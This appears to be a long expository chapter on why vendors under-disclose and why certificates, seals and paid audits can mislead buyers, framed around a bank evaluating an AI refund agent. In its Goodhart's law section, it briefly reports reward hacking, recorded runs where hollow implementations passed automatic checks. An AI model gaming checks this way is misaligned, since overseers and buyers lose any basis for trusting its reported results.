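Grossman imagines someone selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as they like but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If a label promises at least six apples, the box must contain exactly six, because a seller with more would have promised more and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty, so every seller with any apples does best to state the true number. Economists call this unravelling, because the best sellers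 have a reason to disclose, then the next best, and so on down to the worst. In Milgrom's version, a salesman chooses which facts to report, and buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever he left out is bad.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, treats the failure of real sellers to disclose in this way as one of the main questions for theory. Part of the answer is that Grossman's buyers can check a claim about a box of apples at no cost, but nobody can check a claim that a refund agent is 99% accurate without first agreeing on what it means. A failure rate depends on which cases the vendor counted and what it treated as a failure. The accuracy claim is closer to Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world.

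Grossman also assumes that the seller knows the quality of its product and that buyers know that the seller knows it. But a start-up may never have measured its agent's failure rate, so a vendor with terrible results can keep quiet and pass for one that never ran the test. This also gives vendors a reason not to run tests they might fail.

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." A bank would struggle to do that. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a limited number of facts, and shows that the salesman may then report the most favourable ones. Suppose an agent's scores on different tests average 70, with a standard deviation of 10. If the vendor reports only the best three scores, they will average about 76 if it ran five tests and about 85 if it ran twenty. A buyer who knows how many tests the vendor ran can correct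 for this. Milgrom assumes the buyer knows, which real buyers often won't, and left the other case for others to study.

*Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and customers disagree about which ones matter, good and bad firms alike may stay silent even if disclosure is free. Buyers also can penalize a vendor for an omission only if they notice it, and a procurement officer with forty folders to read may never think about the test that a vendor left out.

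Grossman proposes warranties as a substitute when buyers can't verify quality but can see a breakdown. Suppose the vendor promises the bank $50 for every wrong refund. Over 10,000 cases, the promise costs $50,000 if the agent is wrong 10% of the time and $100,000 if it is wrong 20% of the time. The worse vendor pays more, as Spence's condition requires, and buyers will suspect a vendor that offers no warranty just as they suspect the seller of an unlabelled box. The bank still has to find the wrong refunds before it can claim for them.

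### What a certifier gains by revealing little

Certifiers also need to make money, which can affect how much they reveal. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) found that a monopoly certifier may profit most by revealing only whether a product meets some minimum standard, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

A certifier can earn more by telling buyers almost nothing than by publishing exactly what products are worth. Suppose vendors' products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, spread evenly, and only the vendor and the certifier can tell what a given product is worth. The certifier passes everything worth more than 0, and buyers assume that any uncertified product is worthless. Certified products are worth 50 on average, so buyers pay 50 for them, and every vendor will pay a fee of just under 50 to avoid looking worthless.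 The certifier therefore takes almost all the money. If it published exact values instead, and buyers still treated uncertified products as worthless, a vendor would pay only if its product was worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee would again be 50, but only half the vendors would pay it, so the certifier would earn about half as much.

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. *Intermediaries Revisited* challenges the common view among legal scholars that certifiers stay accurate because they need to protect their reputations. It points out that even the most established certifiers have repeatedly been accused of laxity, self-dealing and collusion.

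*Coarse Grades* argues that simple grades can give the public more information overall because more sellers agree to be graded, so a certifier that issues only a pass or fail isn't necessarily hiding something for profit. A vendor with a mediocre score might refuse to have it published but accept a plain pass. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory label on large appliances gives the exact figure. Refund agents have no mandatory label, so a bank may have to choose between a coarse certificate that many vendors hold and a detailed one that few will apply for.

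*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) shows that even a self-interested certifier can give sellers more reason to make high-quality products. Sellers still choose lower quality than they would if buyers had full information.

### Goodhart's law

The Bayes example held the pass rates fixed. In practice, vendors respond to a test once sales depend on it, and a pass may become weaker evidence. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who originally observed that a pattern in statistics usually breaks down when someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

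Regressional Goodhart comes from choosing winners by a noisy score. Suppose a bank picks the vendor with the highest test score, and each score is the agent's true quality plus luck. If luck and quality vary equally between vendors, a winner that scored 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this. This variant is the easiest to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking basketball players by height alone and suggests Bayes' rule as the apparent remedy. The top scorer is still the bank's best choice, but the bank should expect less of it than its score suggests.

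Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a measure far beyond the range where it worked. Test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, is a reasonable sign of careful engineering at ordinary levels. If a certificate required 100% coverage, a vendor could reach it with tests that run every line and check nothing. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses test coverage as an example of extremal Goodhart. It also puts in this class 2,243 recorded runs in which hollow implementations satisfied an automatic check.

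In the causal variant, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Suppose an auditor notices that vendors with a written plan for handling security incidents have fewer incidents. Careful vendors write such plans, but they also take many other precautions. If the auditor makes the plan compulsory, a careless vendor can download a template and change nothing else. The vendor may do this without intending to deceive anyone, believing that the plan has made it safer.

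In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, which may not be true, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A vendor does much the same if it obtains the certifier's test cases and tunes its agent to those cases alone. Holmström and Milgrom's teacher, who drills pupils on what the test covers, is a milder example.

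Using more test cases reduces the role of luck in a high score, but a vendor that has seen them all can still tune its agent to them. Keeping the cases secret makes that tuning harder but doesn't reduce the role of luck.

The harm the pressure does also depends on the kind of error in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, where it makes things worse. They prove that the strong form is more likely when very large gaps between the measure and the goal are not too rare. Picking the top scorer is fairly safe if no vendor's score can be more than a few points too high. But if a few vendors can get perfect scores with terrible agents, a bank that insists on the highest score may buy one of those agents.

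### Trust, checking and penalties

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models the AI market as a whole and shows what might keep developers reliable when users would rather not check. It defines trust as reduced checking, as Perret and colleagues do, and studies repeated dealings between users and developers. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them.

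A developer in this model makes either safe systems, at an extra cost, or unsafe ones, at the risk of a penalty. Users have five strategies. Three are to always adopt without checking, to never adopt, and to adopt and check every round, leaving if the system proves unsafe. The other two also start by checking every round. One cuts back to occasional checks after several safe rounds in a row, and the other cuts back after a run of unsafe rounds, when the user has already stopped adopting.

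In the main simulations, a safe system is worth 4 per round to a user and an unsafe one −0.2 times as much, a loss of 0.8. A developer earns 4 whenever a user adopts its system. Safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. With ten rounds and a checking cost of 0.5, the average payoffs per round for four of the strategies are:

| User's strategy | User, safe system | Developer, safe system | User, unsafe system | Developer, unsafe system |
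|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4.00 | 3.50 | −0.80 | 3.90 |
| Check every round | 3.50 | 3.50 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Check less after three safe rounds | 3.76 | 3.50 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Never adopt | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

As long as systems are safe, each user does best by not checking. But if nobody checks, a developer earns 3.90 from an unsafe system and only 3.50 from a safe one. A user who checks leaves after one bad round, which cuts the unsafe developer's income from that user by nine-tenths. With these payoffs, safety is more profitable once about 12% of adopters check, so a small minority of careful users can protect the rest. But checking lowers their own payoffs, so each of them would be better off leaving it to others.

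Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes. Developers may make unsafe systems that nobody adopts, which is stable if unsafe AI harms users. Unsafe systems may also be widely adopted, which is stable if users still benefit on balance and the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety. Or everyone may adopt safe systems, which is stable if the penalty is larger than that cost. They conclude that this last outcome also requires users who can afford to check at least occasionally.

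Once everyone has adopted safe systems, the penalty alone is enough to make developers keep them safe, and users don't check at all. Checking mostly affects whether the market reaches that point. If unsafe AI harms users, a market with a large penalty can still get stuck with no adoption.

Low checking costs can also make up for a weak penalty, at least for a while. In simulations with a penalty of only 0.1, developers quickly turned to safe systems when checking cost little. When it cost 0.5, they alternated between safe and unsafe systems, and when it cost 1, adoption collapsed. Safe development survived higher checking costs when the simulated users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. In the main simulations with this kind of learning, safe development died out only when checking cost 2, half a safe system's value to the user.

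The model's penalty applies whenever a user adopts an unsafe system, even if that user never checks. Real regulators miss some unsafe systems, and if they catch one in ten, the fine has to be more than ten times the extra cost of safety to have the same effect.

Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all users and developers as alike, represent regulators only through the penalty, and ignore the possibility that some failures stay hidden. Their developers are also either always safe or always unsafe, so none behaves well until users stop checking and then changes, as one player in Perret and colleagues' model does.

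The model assumes that checking always reveals the truth, so developers have no signals to manipulate. For buyers who depend on certificates and test scores, this is its most important limitation. If a developer could leave its system unsafe and pay for documents that satisfy everyone who checks, it would earn 3.90 minus the cost of the documents, with the same penalty of 0.1, compared with 3.50 for a safe system. Faking would be more profitable if the documents cost less than 0.4, and the careful 12% would no longer protect anyone.

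Bashir and colleagues recommend making checks cheaper through standardised documentation, accessible audits and reports from testers who try to break the system. Those measures would help in their model because its users see how a system behaves. If users see only the documents, safe development is more profitable only when the penalty plus the cost of faking the documents exceeds the extra cost of safety.

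## Website security seals: who buys them and what they test

A website seal is a small image, often near the checkout button, meant to show visitors that an outside company has checked the site. Privacy seals cover what a site does with people's data, and security seals cover how easily someone could break into the site. The site pays for either kind. Because seals are public, researchers can compare sites that have one with sites that don't, which is much harder with documents that only a bank's security team sees.

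Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues (2014), in *Clubbing Seals*, examined ten sellers of security seals, including the antivirus companies McAfee and Symantec. Prices ranged from $84 to $2,388 a year. The site owner adds a few lines of code to its pages to load the seal's image from the seller's server. The seller's software then scans the site automatically, usually every day or every week, for known kinds of flaws and, in some cases, malware. Eight of the ten sellers could not scan the pages behind a login, where a shop keeps its customers' accounts.

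If the scan finds a flaw, the site's owner gets a report and typically a few days to fix it. If the flaw isn't fixed, seven of the ten sellers make the seal invisible, so visitors can't tell a site that failed from one that never bought a seal. Two others leave the seal up and change only the page it links to. Symantec's Norton seal, the most common of the ten, stayed up whatever the scan found. Shoppers don't see the scan report, though a bank could ask a vendor for it.

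### The sites that had TRUSTe's seal

TRUSTe sold the best-known privacy seal of the 2000s. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) asked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it. His sample was about 529,000 sites that were among the web's most visited, according to a large US internet provider. He also studied the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about American businesses.

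Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tests websites, as his benchmark. The software enters a new email address in each sign-up form and counts the messages that follow. It also downloads the programs a site offers, installs them on an isolated virtual computer, and looks for spyware. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
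|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

An untrustworthy site was 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have TRUSTe's seal, so by Bayes' rule, visitors who saw the seal should have trusted the site less than before. The drop should have been small, because about 95% of the certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests.

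The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. A more serious worry is that TRUSTe's customers ran complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. A site with no forms and no downloads can hardly send spam or spread spyware. Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups. The estimated effect shrank by at least a third but was still statistically significant, so complexity probably explains only part of the gap.

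BBBOnLine's record was better, but the numbers are small. If its members had been no better than other sites, there would have been about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer bad ones. Its checks were stricter than those of TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' own reports. BBBOnLine applicants had to belong to the Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. The process was slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau's other seal, for reliability, had some 50,000 members and checked each one less closely. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than the ones with the privacy seal.

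### TRUSTe's reply and the Federal Trade Commission's case

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This doesn't help its case much, because if the rejected applicants were worse than the accepted ones, the untrustworthy share of all applicants was even higher than the 5.4% found among certified sites.

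TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, though it conceded that its own errors went the other way. This objection is stronger, because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or forbid bundling spyware with downloads. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, promised free gifts to people who completed a series of offers. An email address entered there received 485 messages a week, but the site's privacy policy allowed it to pass addresses on. TRUSTe may have certified what it said it certified, but visitors wanted to know whether they could safely enter their email address. Edelman answers that visitors don't know the rules and take a seal as a general sign of good conduct.

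TRUSTe said that FunWebProducts, one of the four sites Edelman had named, had never been certified and was on the published member list because of a database error. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the list also included six nearly identical sites from the same company, and that some of the seven had been on it for at least 17 months. If all seven were in his sample and none was certified, 43 of the remaining 917 sites (4.7%) were untrustworthy, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

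In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it promised. TRUSTe had also let customers keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It agreed to pay $200,000, and the FTC (2015) finalized the settlement the following March. If TRUSTe's membership stayed near the 1,554 sites it had in January 2006, it owed about 11,000 rechecks over those seven years and skipped roughly a tenth of them. The FTC's complaint concerned TRUSTe's procedures, not its members' behavior, so the case doesn't confirm Edelman's figures. The FTC had itself endorsed private seals as an alternative to regulation in 1999, citing both TRUSTe and BBBOnLine.

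### Bad sites buying seals, or seals making sites careless

Certified sites were worse, perhaps because untrustworthy sites were keener to buy the seal (adverse selection), or because sites became careless once they had it, since visitors trusted them anyway. A visitor deciding whether to believe a seal doesn't need to know which is true. But the difference matters for the argument that developers shift effort from reliability to signals, because that argument predicts carelessness, while adverse selection could happen even if no site changed its behaviour.

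Edelman's data support the first explanation but can't test the second. He rated each site only once, so he couldn't see whether any site got worse after buying the seal. He also recovered TRUSTe's old member lists from the Internet Archive and applied the current ratings to them. Of the January 2000 members, 1.8% were rated untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the January 2006 members. Since all the ratings date from the same period, the rise must come from changes in who the members were, rather than from members behaving worse over time. But some bad members from 2000 may have shut down before SiteAdvisor could rate them, which would make the early lists look cleaner than they were.

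The 3.4% figure covers all of TRUSTe's members, while the 5.4% figure covers only those among the most visited sites, so "more than twice as likely" describes popular sites. Edelman also cites a study of 34 well-known sites certified as of 2001 that found the seals mostly delivered what they promised. This is consistent with a scheme that began with reputable companies and attracted worse ones later.

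The order of events is known in a few cases. In January 2005 Edelman reported that advertising software from a company called eZula was getting onto computers without their owners' consent. Days later, TRUSTe's newsletter promoted its certification of eZula. The bad behaviour therefore can't have been a response to the publicity, though Edelman doesn't say how long eZula had held the certificate. The skipped rechecks would have made it easier for other members to become careless unnoticed, but they aren't evidence that any did. To find out, someone would have to rate the same sites before and after they bought a seal and compare them with similar sites that never bought one.

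### What the security scans missed

SiteAdvisor's ratings covered behaviour that TRUSTe had never promised to check. Van Goethem and colleagues gave the sellers of security seals a fairer test, because these sellers advertised that they found flaws. They built an online shop with 12 known flaws and had eight of the ten sellers scan it. The best scanner found five of the 11 flaws relevant to it, and two scanners found none. Those two looked for open ports on the server and for certain files, which reveals almost nothing about flaws in the shop itself.

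The researchers chose the flaws and acknowledge that some could be called exotic, so another test shop might have produced different scores. But one was a textbook database flaw, and only four of the eight scanners found it. Three general-purpose scanners that security testers use found five or six of the 11 flaws, so better software than most of the sellers used was already available. Van Goethem and colleagues suggest that because a false alarm can remove the seal from a paying customer's site, sellers may prefer scanners that miss real flaws to scanners that report imaginary ones.

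The researchers also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to test them by hand. Nine agreed, and the researchers spent at most one working day on each. They found serious flaws in seven of the nine, and in six they found easy-to-find flaws that the seal sellers had missed. At three of the four shops, they could order goods at prices they had made up. The result shows that a site can pass regular scans while having flaws that one person can find in a day. The nine sites may not be typical, and the researchers didn't test any sites without seals by hand, so the result can't show that sites with seals are less secure than others.

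For a comparison with other sites, they searched the web for the ten seals and found 8,302 sites that used them, more than a third of which were shops. They could match 2,238 of these with a site of the same type and similar popularity that had no seal. They then looked for nine outward signs of good or bad security practice, and only three differed significantly:

| Protective measure | Sites with seals | Sites without seals |
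|---|---|---|
| Cookies that scripts on the page can't read | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| Hidden tokens that guard forms against forged requests | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| A setting that limits which sites can embed the page | 3.7% | 5.1% |

Van Goethem and colleagues conclude that sites with seals follow good practice no better than other sites. That seems right overall, though sites with seals do better on the cookie setting, the only one of the three practices that they cite evidence for linking to fewer break-ins. The security seals look uninformative, whereas sites with TRUSTe's seal were slightly less trustworthy than sites without it.

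In 2010 the FTC charged that ControlScan, which sold privacy and security seals, had issued some of them with "little or no verification". Its seals showed the current date, which suggested a daily review, but it reviewed some sites only weekly and did no continuing review of others. The company's founder gave up $102,000. ControlScan couldn't pay the $750,000 judgment against it, so the court suspended the judgment.

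### Whether seals raise sales

Sellers of seals, and the sites that buy them, benefit only if shoppers take the seals into account, and shoppers say they do. In TrustedSite's *The State of Ecommerce Trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,295 Americans, 82% said they would be more likely to trust an unfamiliar site if it displayed a verified badge. But TrustedSite sells such badges, and what people say in a survey may not match what they do at checkout.

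*Two Essays on Trust in Supply Chain Management* (Özpolat, 2011) provides better evidence. It analyses a 2007 experiment at 493 online shops, in which a seal seller displayed its seal to a random half of the visitors. Shoppers completed 25.1% of their carts with the seal and 23.3% without it, so the seal raised the number of completed orders by about 7.5%. The experiment covered 288,169 carts, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (Özpolat et al., 2013) also found that a seal increased purchases, in a second randomised experiment with 9,098 shopping sessions at one retailer.

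Seal sellers ran both experiments, and a company whose seal had no effect would have had little reason to share its data. Earlier surveys and laboratory studies, which Özpolat reviews, gave mixed results, and several found no effect. Some support comes from a source that doesn't sell seals. Hui and Liu (2022) studied a system fault that removed the quality certificates from every listing on eBay, and found that the certificates had increased advertising sales. However, these were eBay's own certificates, not seals that a shop buys from an outside firm.

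In the 493-shop experiment, the seal helped small shops and new customers most. *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) reports from the same kind of data that displaying more than two seals can reduce completed purchases. This is less certain than the main result because the shops chose how many other seals to show, and shops that show many seals may put customers off in other ways.

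Shoppers may respond more to a familiar name on a seal than to the check behind it. Trust Signals' *Do Trust Badges Work?*, an article on a trade blog, describes a 2023 test by the research firm Baymard in which an invented padlock seal outperformed several genuine but little-known ones. The Norton seal was nearly 20 times as likely as two others to give shoppers the best sense of trust, although the same company owned all three and ran the same certification for each. The test measured impressions, not purchases, but it fits what Van Goethem and colleagues saw among the ten security seals, where the two most popular came from well-known antivirus companies and price did not seem to affect popularity.

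Edelman's 2006 draft of his study contains a simple rule for when a seal is worth buying. A site profits from one if

n × π × p × r > c

where n is the number of visitors a year, π the profit on a sale, p the share of visitors who take the seal at face value, r the increase in their chance of buying, and c the yearly cost of the seal. An obscure shop has a larger r than a famous one, whether or not it is honest.

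The 2007 experiment gives a rough value for p × r of 1.8 percentage points among shoppers who had put something in a cart. If a security seal works equally well, a shop with 10,000 carts a year and a profit of $20 per order would gain 10,000 × 20 × 0.018 = $3,600 a year. That is more than any of the ten sellers charged. An insecure shop would gain just as much, and it would avoid much of the cost of repairs if the scanner missed more than half of its flaws.

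## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

A seal seller that fails too many websites loses customers, and auditors have the same problem. The company under audit usually picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the business has a reason to be lenient. To find out how common leniency is, someone has to measure the same things again and compare the results with the audit reports, because a lenient auditor's report on a bad client looks like an honest auditor's report on a good one.

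Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. They changed how some of the auditors were hired and paid, then measured the effect on the audit reports and on pollution. Because they chose the affected plants at random, their study is the best evidence on whether the conflict of interest matters and whether it can be fixed.

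### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a plant that could pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent a report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

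Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Audit prices were consistent with this. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. An auditor who took every reading at such a plant would have lost about 16,000 rupees, plus the business of any customers who left over a bad report.

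The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
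3. Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a plant that barely passes attracts less attention than one that looks remarkably clean. Under the new rules, the share of audits that falsely reported a passing reading was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%.

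Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found the same improvement. The same firm reported truthfully on one plant and slanted its report on another, depending on who had hired it and whether anyone might check, so the new rules didn't work by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

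Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. This is the study's most encouraging result for the argument that sellers put effort into signals when signals are cheaper than reliability, because some plants cleaned up once they could no longer buy a lenient report.

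### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue, sensibly but without having measured it, that the parts depend on each other. A plant could undo the effect of higher fees by bribing the auditor, unless someone repeats the readings. Repeating the readings does little if the plant still picks the auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

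They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but it can't have been the only reason the auditors were honest. They estimate that doing the work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more in travel and laboratory tests than inventing the numbers, while moving from the least accurate quarter to the most accurate half earned an auditor only 17,500 more. Fear of losing the certificate or the next year's assignments probably made up some of the difference.

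The surprise visits made that fear realistic. Suppose an auditor invents readings at ten plants and each plant has a one in five chance of a repeat visit. The chance that nobody revisits any of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Pollution varies from week to week, so a single mismatch might be innocent, but an auditor who invents every reading will have too many mismatches for that variation to explain.

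Even an honestly reported reading could make a plant look cleaner than it usually was, because plants under both sets of rules knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters properly that day. Around three in ten plants filed no report under either set of rules. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other industries or countries. The bank buying a refund agent is also in a weaker position than Gujarat's regulator, because it can't order a start-up to accept a randomly chosen auditor.

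### FedRAMP and Microsoft's GCC High

The US government checks auditors' work when it approves cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers instead of the customer's. Under a programme called FedRAMP, the supplier hires and pays an assessor from a list of approved firms, and FedRAMP's staff then review the assessment. If they approve the service, other agencies can use it without repeating the whole security review.

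In 2026 ProPublica reported how this worked for GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. The investigation draws on internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Microsoft disputes parts of it.

The Justice Department reviewed GCC High after Microsoft's assessor did, accepted it in early 2020 and soon deployed it. FedRAMP's staff began their own review that April and asked for diagrams showing how data travels between servers and how Microsoft encrypts it on the way. When Microsoft replied that this was too challenging, the staff suggested starting with the email service alone. Months later the company sent a paper about its encryption strategy that didn't say where along the way the data is encrypted and decrypted. Members of the FedRAMP team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied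 such detail. By October 2023 FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions without getting the diagrams. It ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and found other ways to share what the diagrams would have shown. Its liaison with FedRAMP admitted the diagrams were always missing something but blamed the lack of any standard for making them. That may be partly fair, although FedRAMP had sent Microsoft a template.

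Microsoft's assessors seem to have had the same difficulty. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in an official report. This brought problems to light, but FedRAMP was also admitting that official reports might omit them, and an agency that read only the report would not have known about them.

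Kratos rejects this account and stands by its assessment. It says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP's rules required, and "absolutely refutes" that it would ever sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet. Kratos doesn't regard its discussions with FedRAMP as a back channel, and Microsoft says it knows of no private channel and that none would have been necessary. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective plan that could have ended in the loss of its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some assessors more training. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, says paying the assessor creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional expectations. It adds that an assessor with doubts should record them as a formal finding so the supplier can fix the problem.

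### When approval comes after adoption

Agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP was reviewing it, and many did. FedRAMP's website listed the product as under review, which was good advertising. Other agencies took the Justice Department's decision as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. Defence contractors bought it too. When FedRAMP ended the review in 2023, Justice Department officials sided with Microsoft. They had a practical reason, since replacing a system in use across the department would have been expensive and difficult.

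A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team got through only two of the many services, found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for and fixed security flaws, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It also wrote in its summary that refusing approval would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP approved GCC High on December 26, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. Microsoft says that it never received the team's criticism and that it has met the conditions.

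The reviewers couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, and none of this proves that it is insecure. But most people who see a government approval assume that someone was able to tell whether the product was secure.

Early adoption can force reviewers to approve a product they should otherwise refuse. Suppose a product brings an agency benefits worth 6, but its expected losses from security failures are 10. If nobody has installed it yet, reviewers should refuse it. Once the agency depends on it, removing it would mean losing the benefits of 6 plus another 7, for a total of 13. That is more than the expected losses of 10 from keeping it, so reviewers should approve it, although they have learned nothing new about its security. An agency that later installs the product because of the approval is making a mistake, since it had nothing to remove and is accepting expected losses of 10 for benefits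 of 6.

A supplier therefore benefits from a slow review if customers can install its product in the meantime, whether or not the supplier causes the delay. This complicates the premise that buyers adopt a product only once they trust it. The Justice Department did review GCC High before using it, but that one decision helped the product spread so widely that the later, more sceptical review could hardly stop it. The bank could end up in the same position if the department that wants the refund agent starts a "temporary" trial while the security team waits for documents. By the time the documents prove inadequate, the clerks who used to handle disputes may have other jobs.

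The General Services Administration now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have the information to decide for themselves. By that standard, it is reasonable to approve a product with a list of warnings. But ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews, so they may rely on the supplier's claims and the assessor the supplier paid.

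### How a SOC 2 audit should work

The bank has asked the start-up for a SOC 2 report, and here too the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the standards for these reports. In the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an AICPA vice president explains that SOC 2 is not a certification, although many vendors advertise it as one. The licensed accountant who signs the report should need as much evidence as they would to give an opinion on a company's financial statements.

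An audit can cover any of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, so a bank worried about wrong refunds should check whether the vendor included it in the audit. Even if it did, the auditor's opinion covers the vendor's controls, not how often the agent fails.

The vendor first describes its system and the controls it relies on. The auditor then decides what to test and how. Control Institute's *Auditor's Opinion* distinguishes two types of report. In a Type I report, the auditor says whether the controls are suitably designed. In a Type II report, the auditor also says whether they operated effectively over a stated period. Suppose the vendor has a rule that employees who leave lose their access to customer data within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor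 checks that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks when each person in a sample of those who left during the period lost access.

A larger sample is more likely to catch a failure. If 5% of former employees kept their access, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 28% of the time, and a sample of 60 would miss them all about 5% of the time. A careful auditor will want a larger sample where a failure would do more harm, so the right size differs from client to client.

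If the auditor finds nothing seriously wrong, the opinion is "unmodified". Otherwise the auditor can qualify the opinion by naming exceptions, give an adverse opinion, or decline to give any opinion for lack of evidence. The former FedRAMP reviewer says Microsoft's assessors couldn't get the information they needed. Auditors in that position should qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Even an unmodified opinion covers only the controls and the period under review, and doesn't guarantee that the vendor will avoid a breach.

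The auditor must also be independent of the client, which has become harder to judge because a third company is often involved. Dozens of software firms sell tools that gather evidence for a SOC 2 audit, for example by reading settings directly from the client's systems. Some of these firms also refer their customers to auditors, or sell the software and the audit as a package. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence, including heavy reliance on one tool provider for clients, deadlines set by the provider, and contracts that make the auditor pay for access to evidence. Independence may also be impaired if the provider controls the audit fee.

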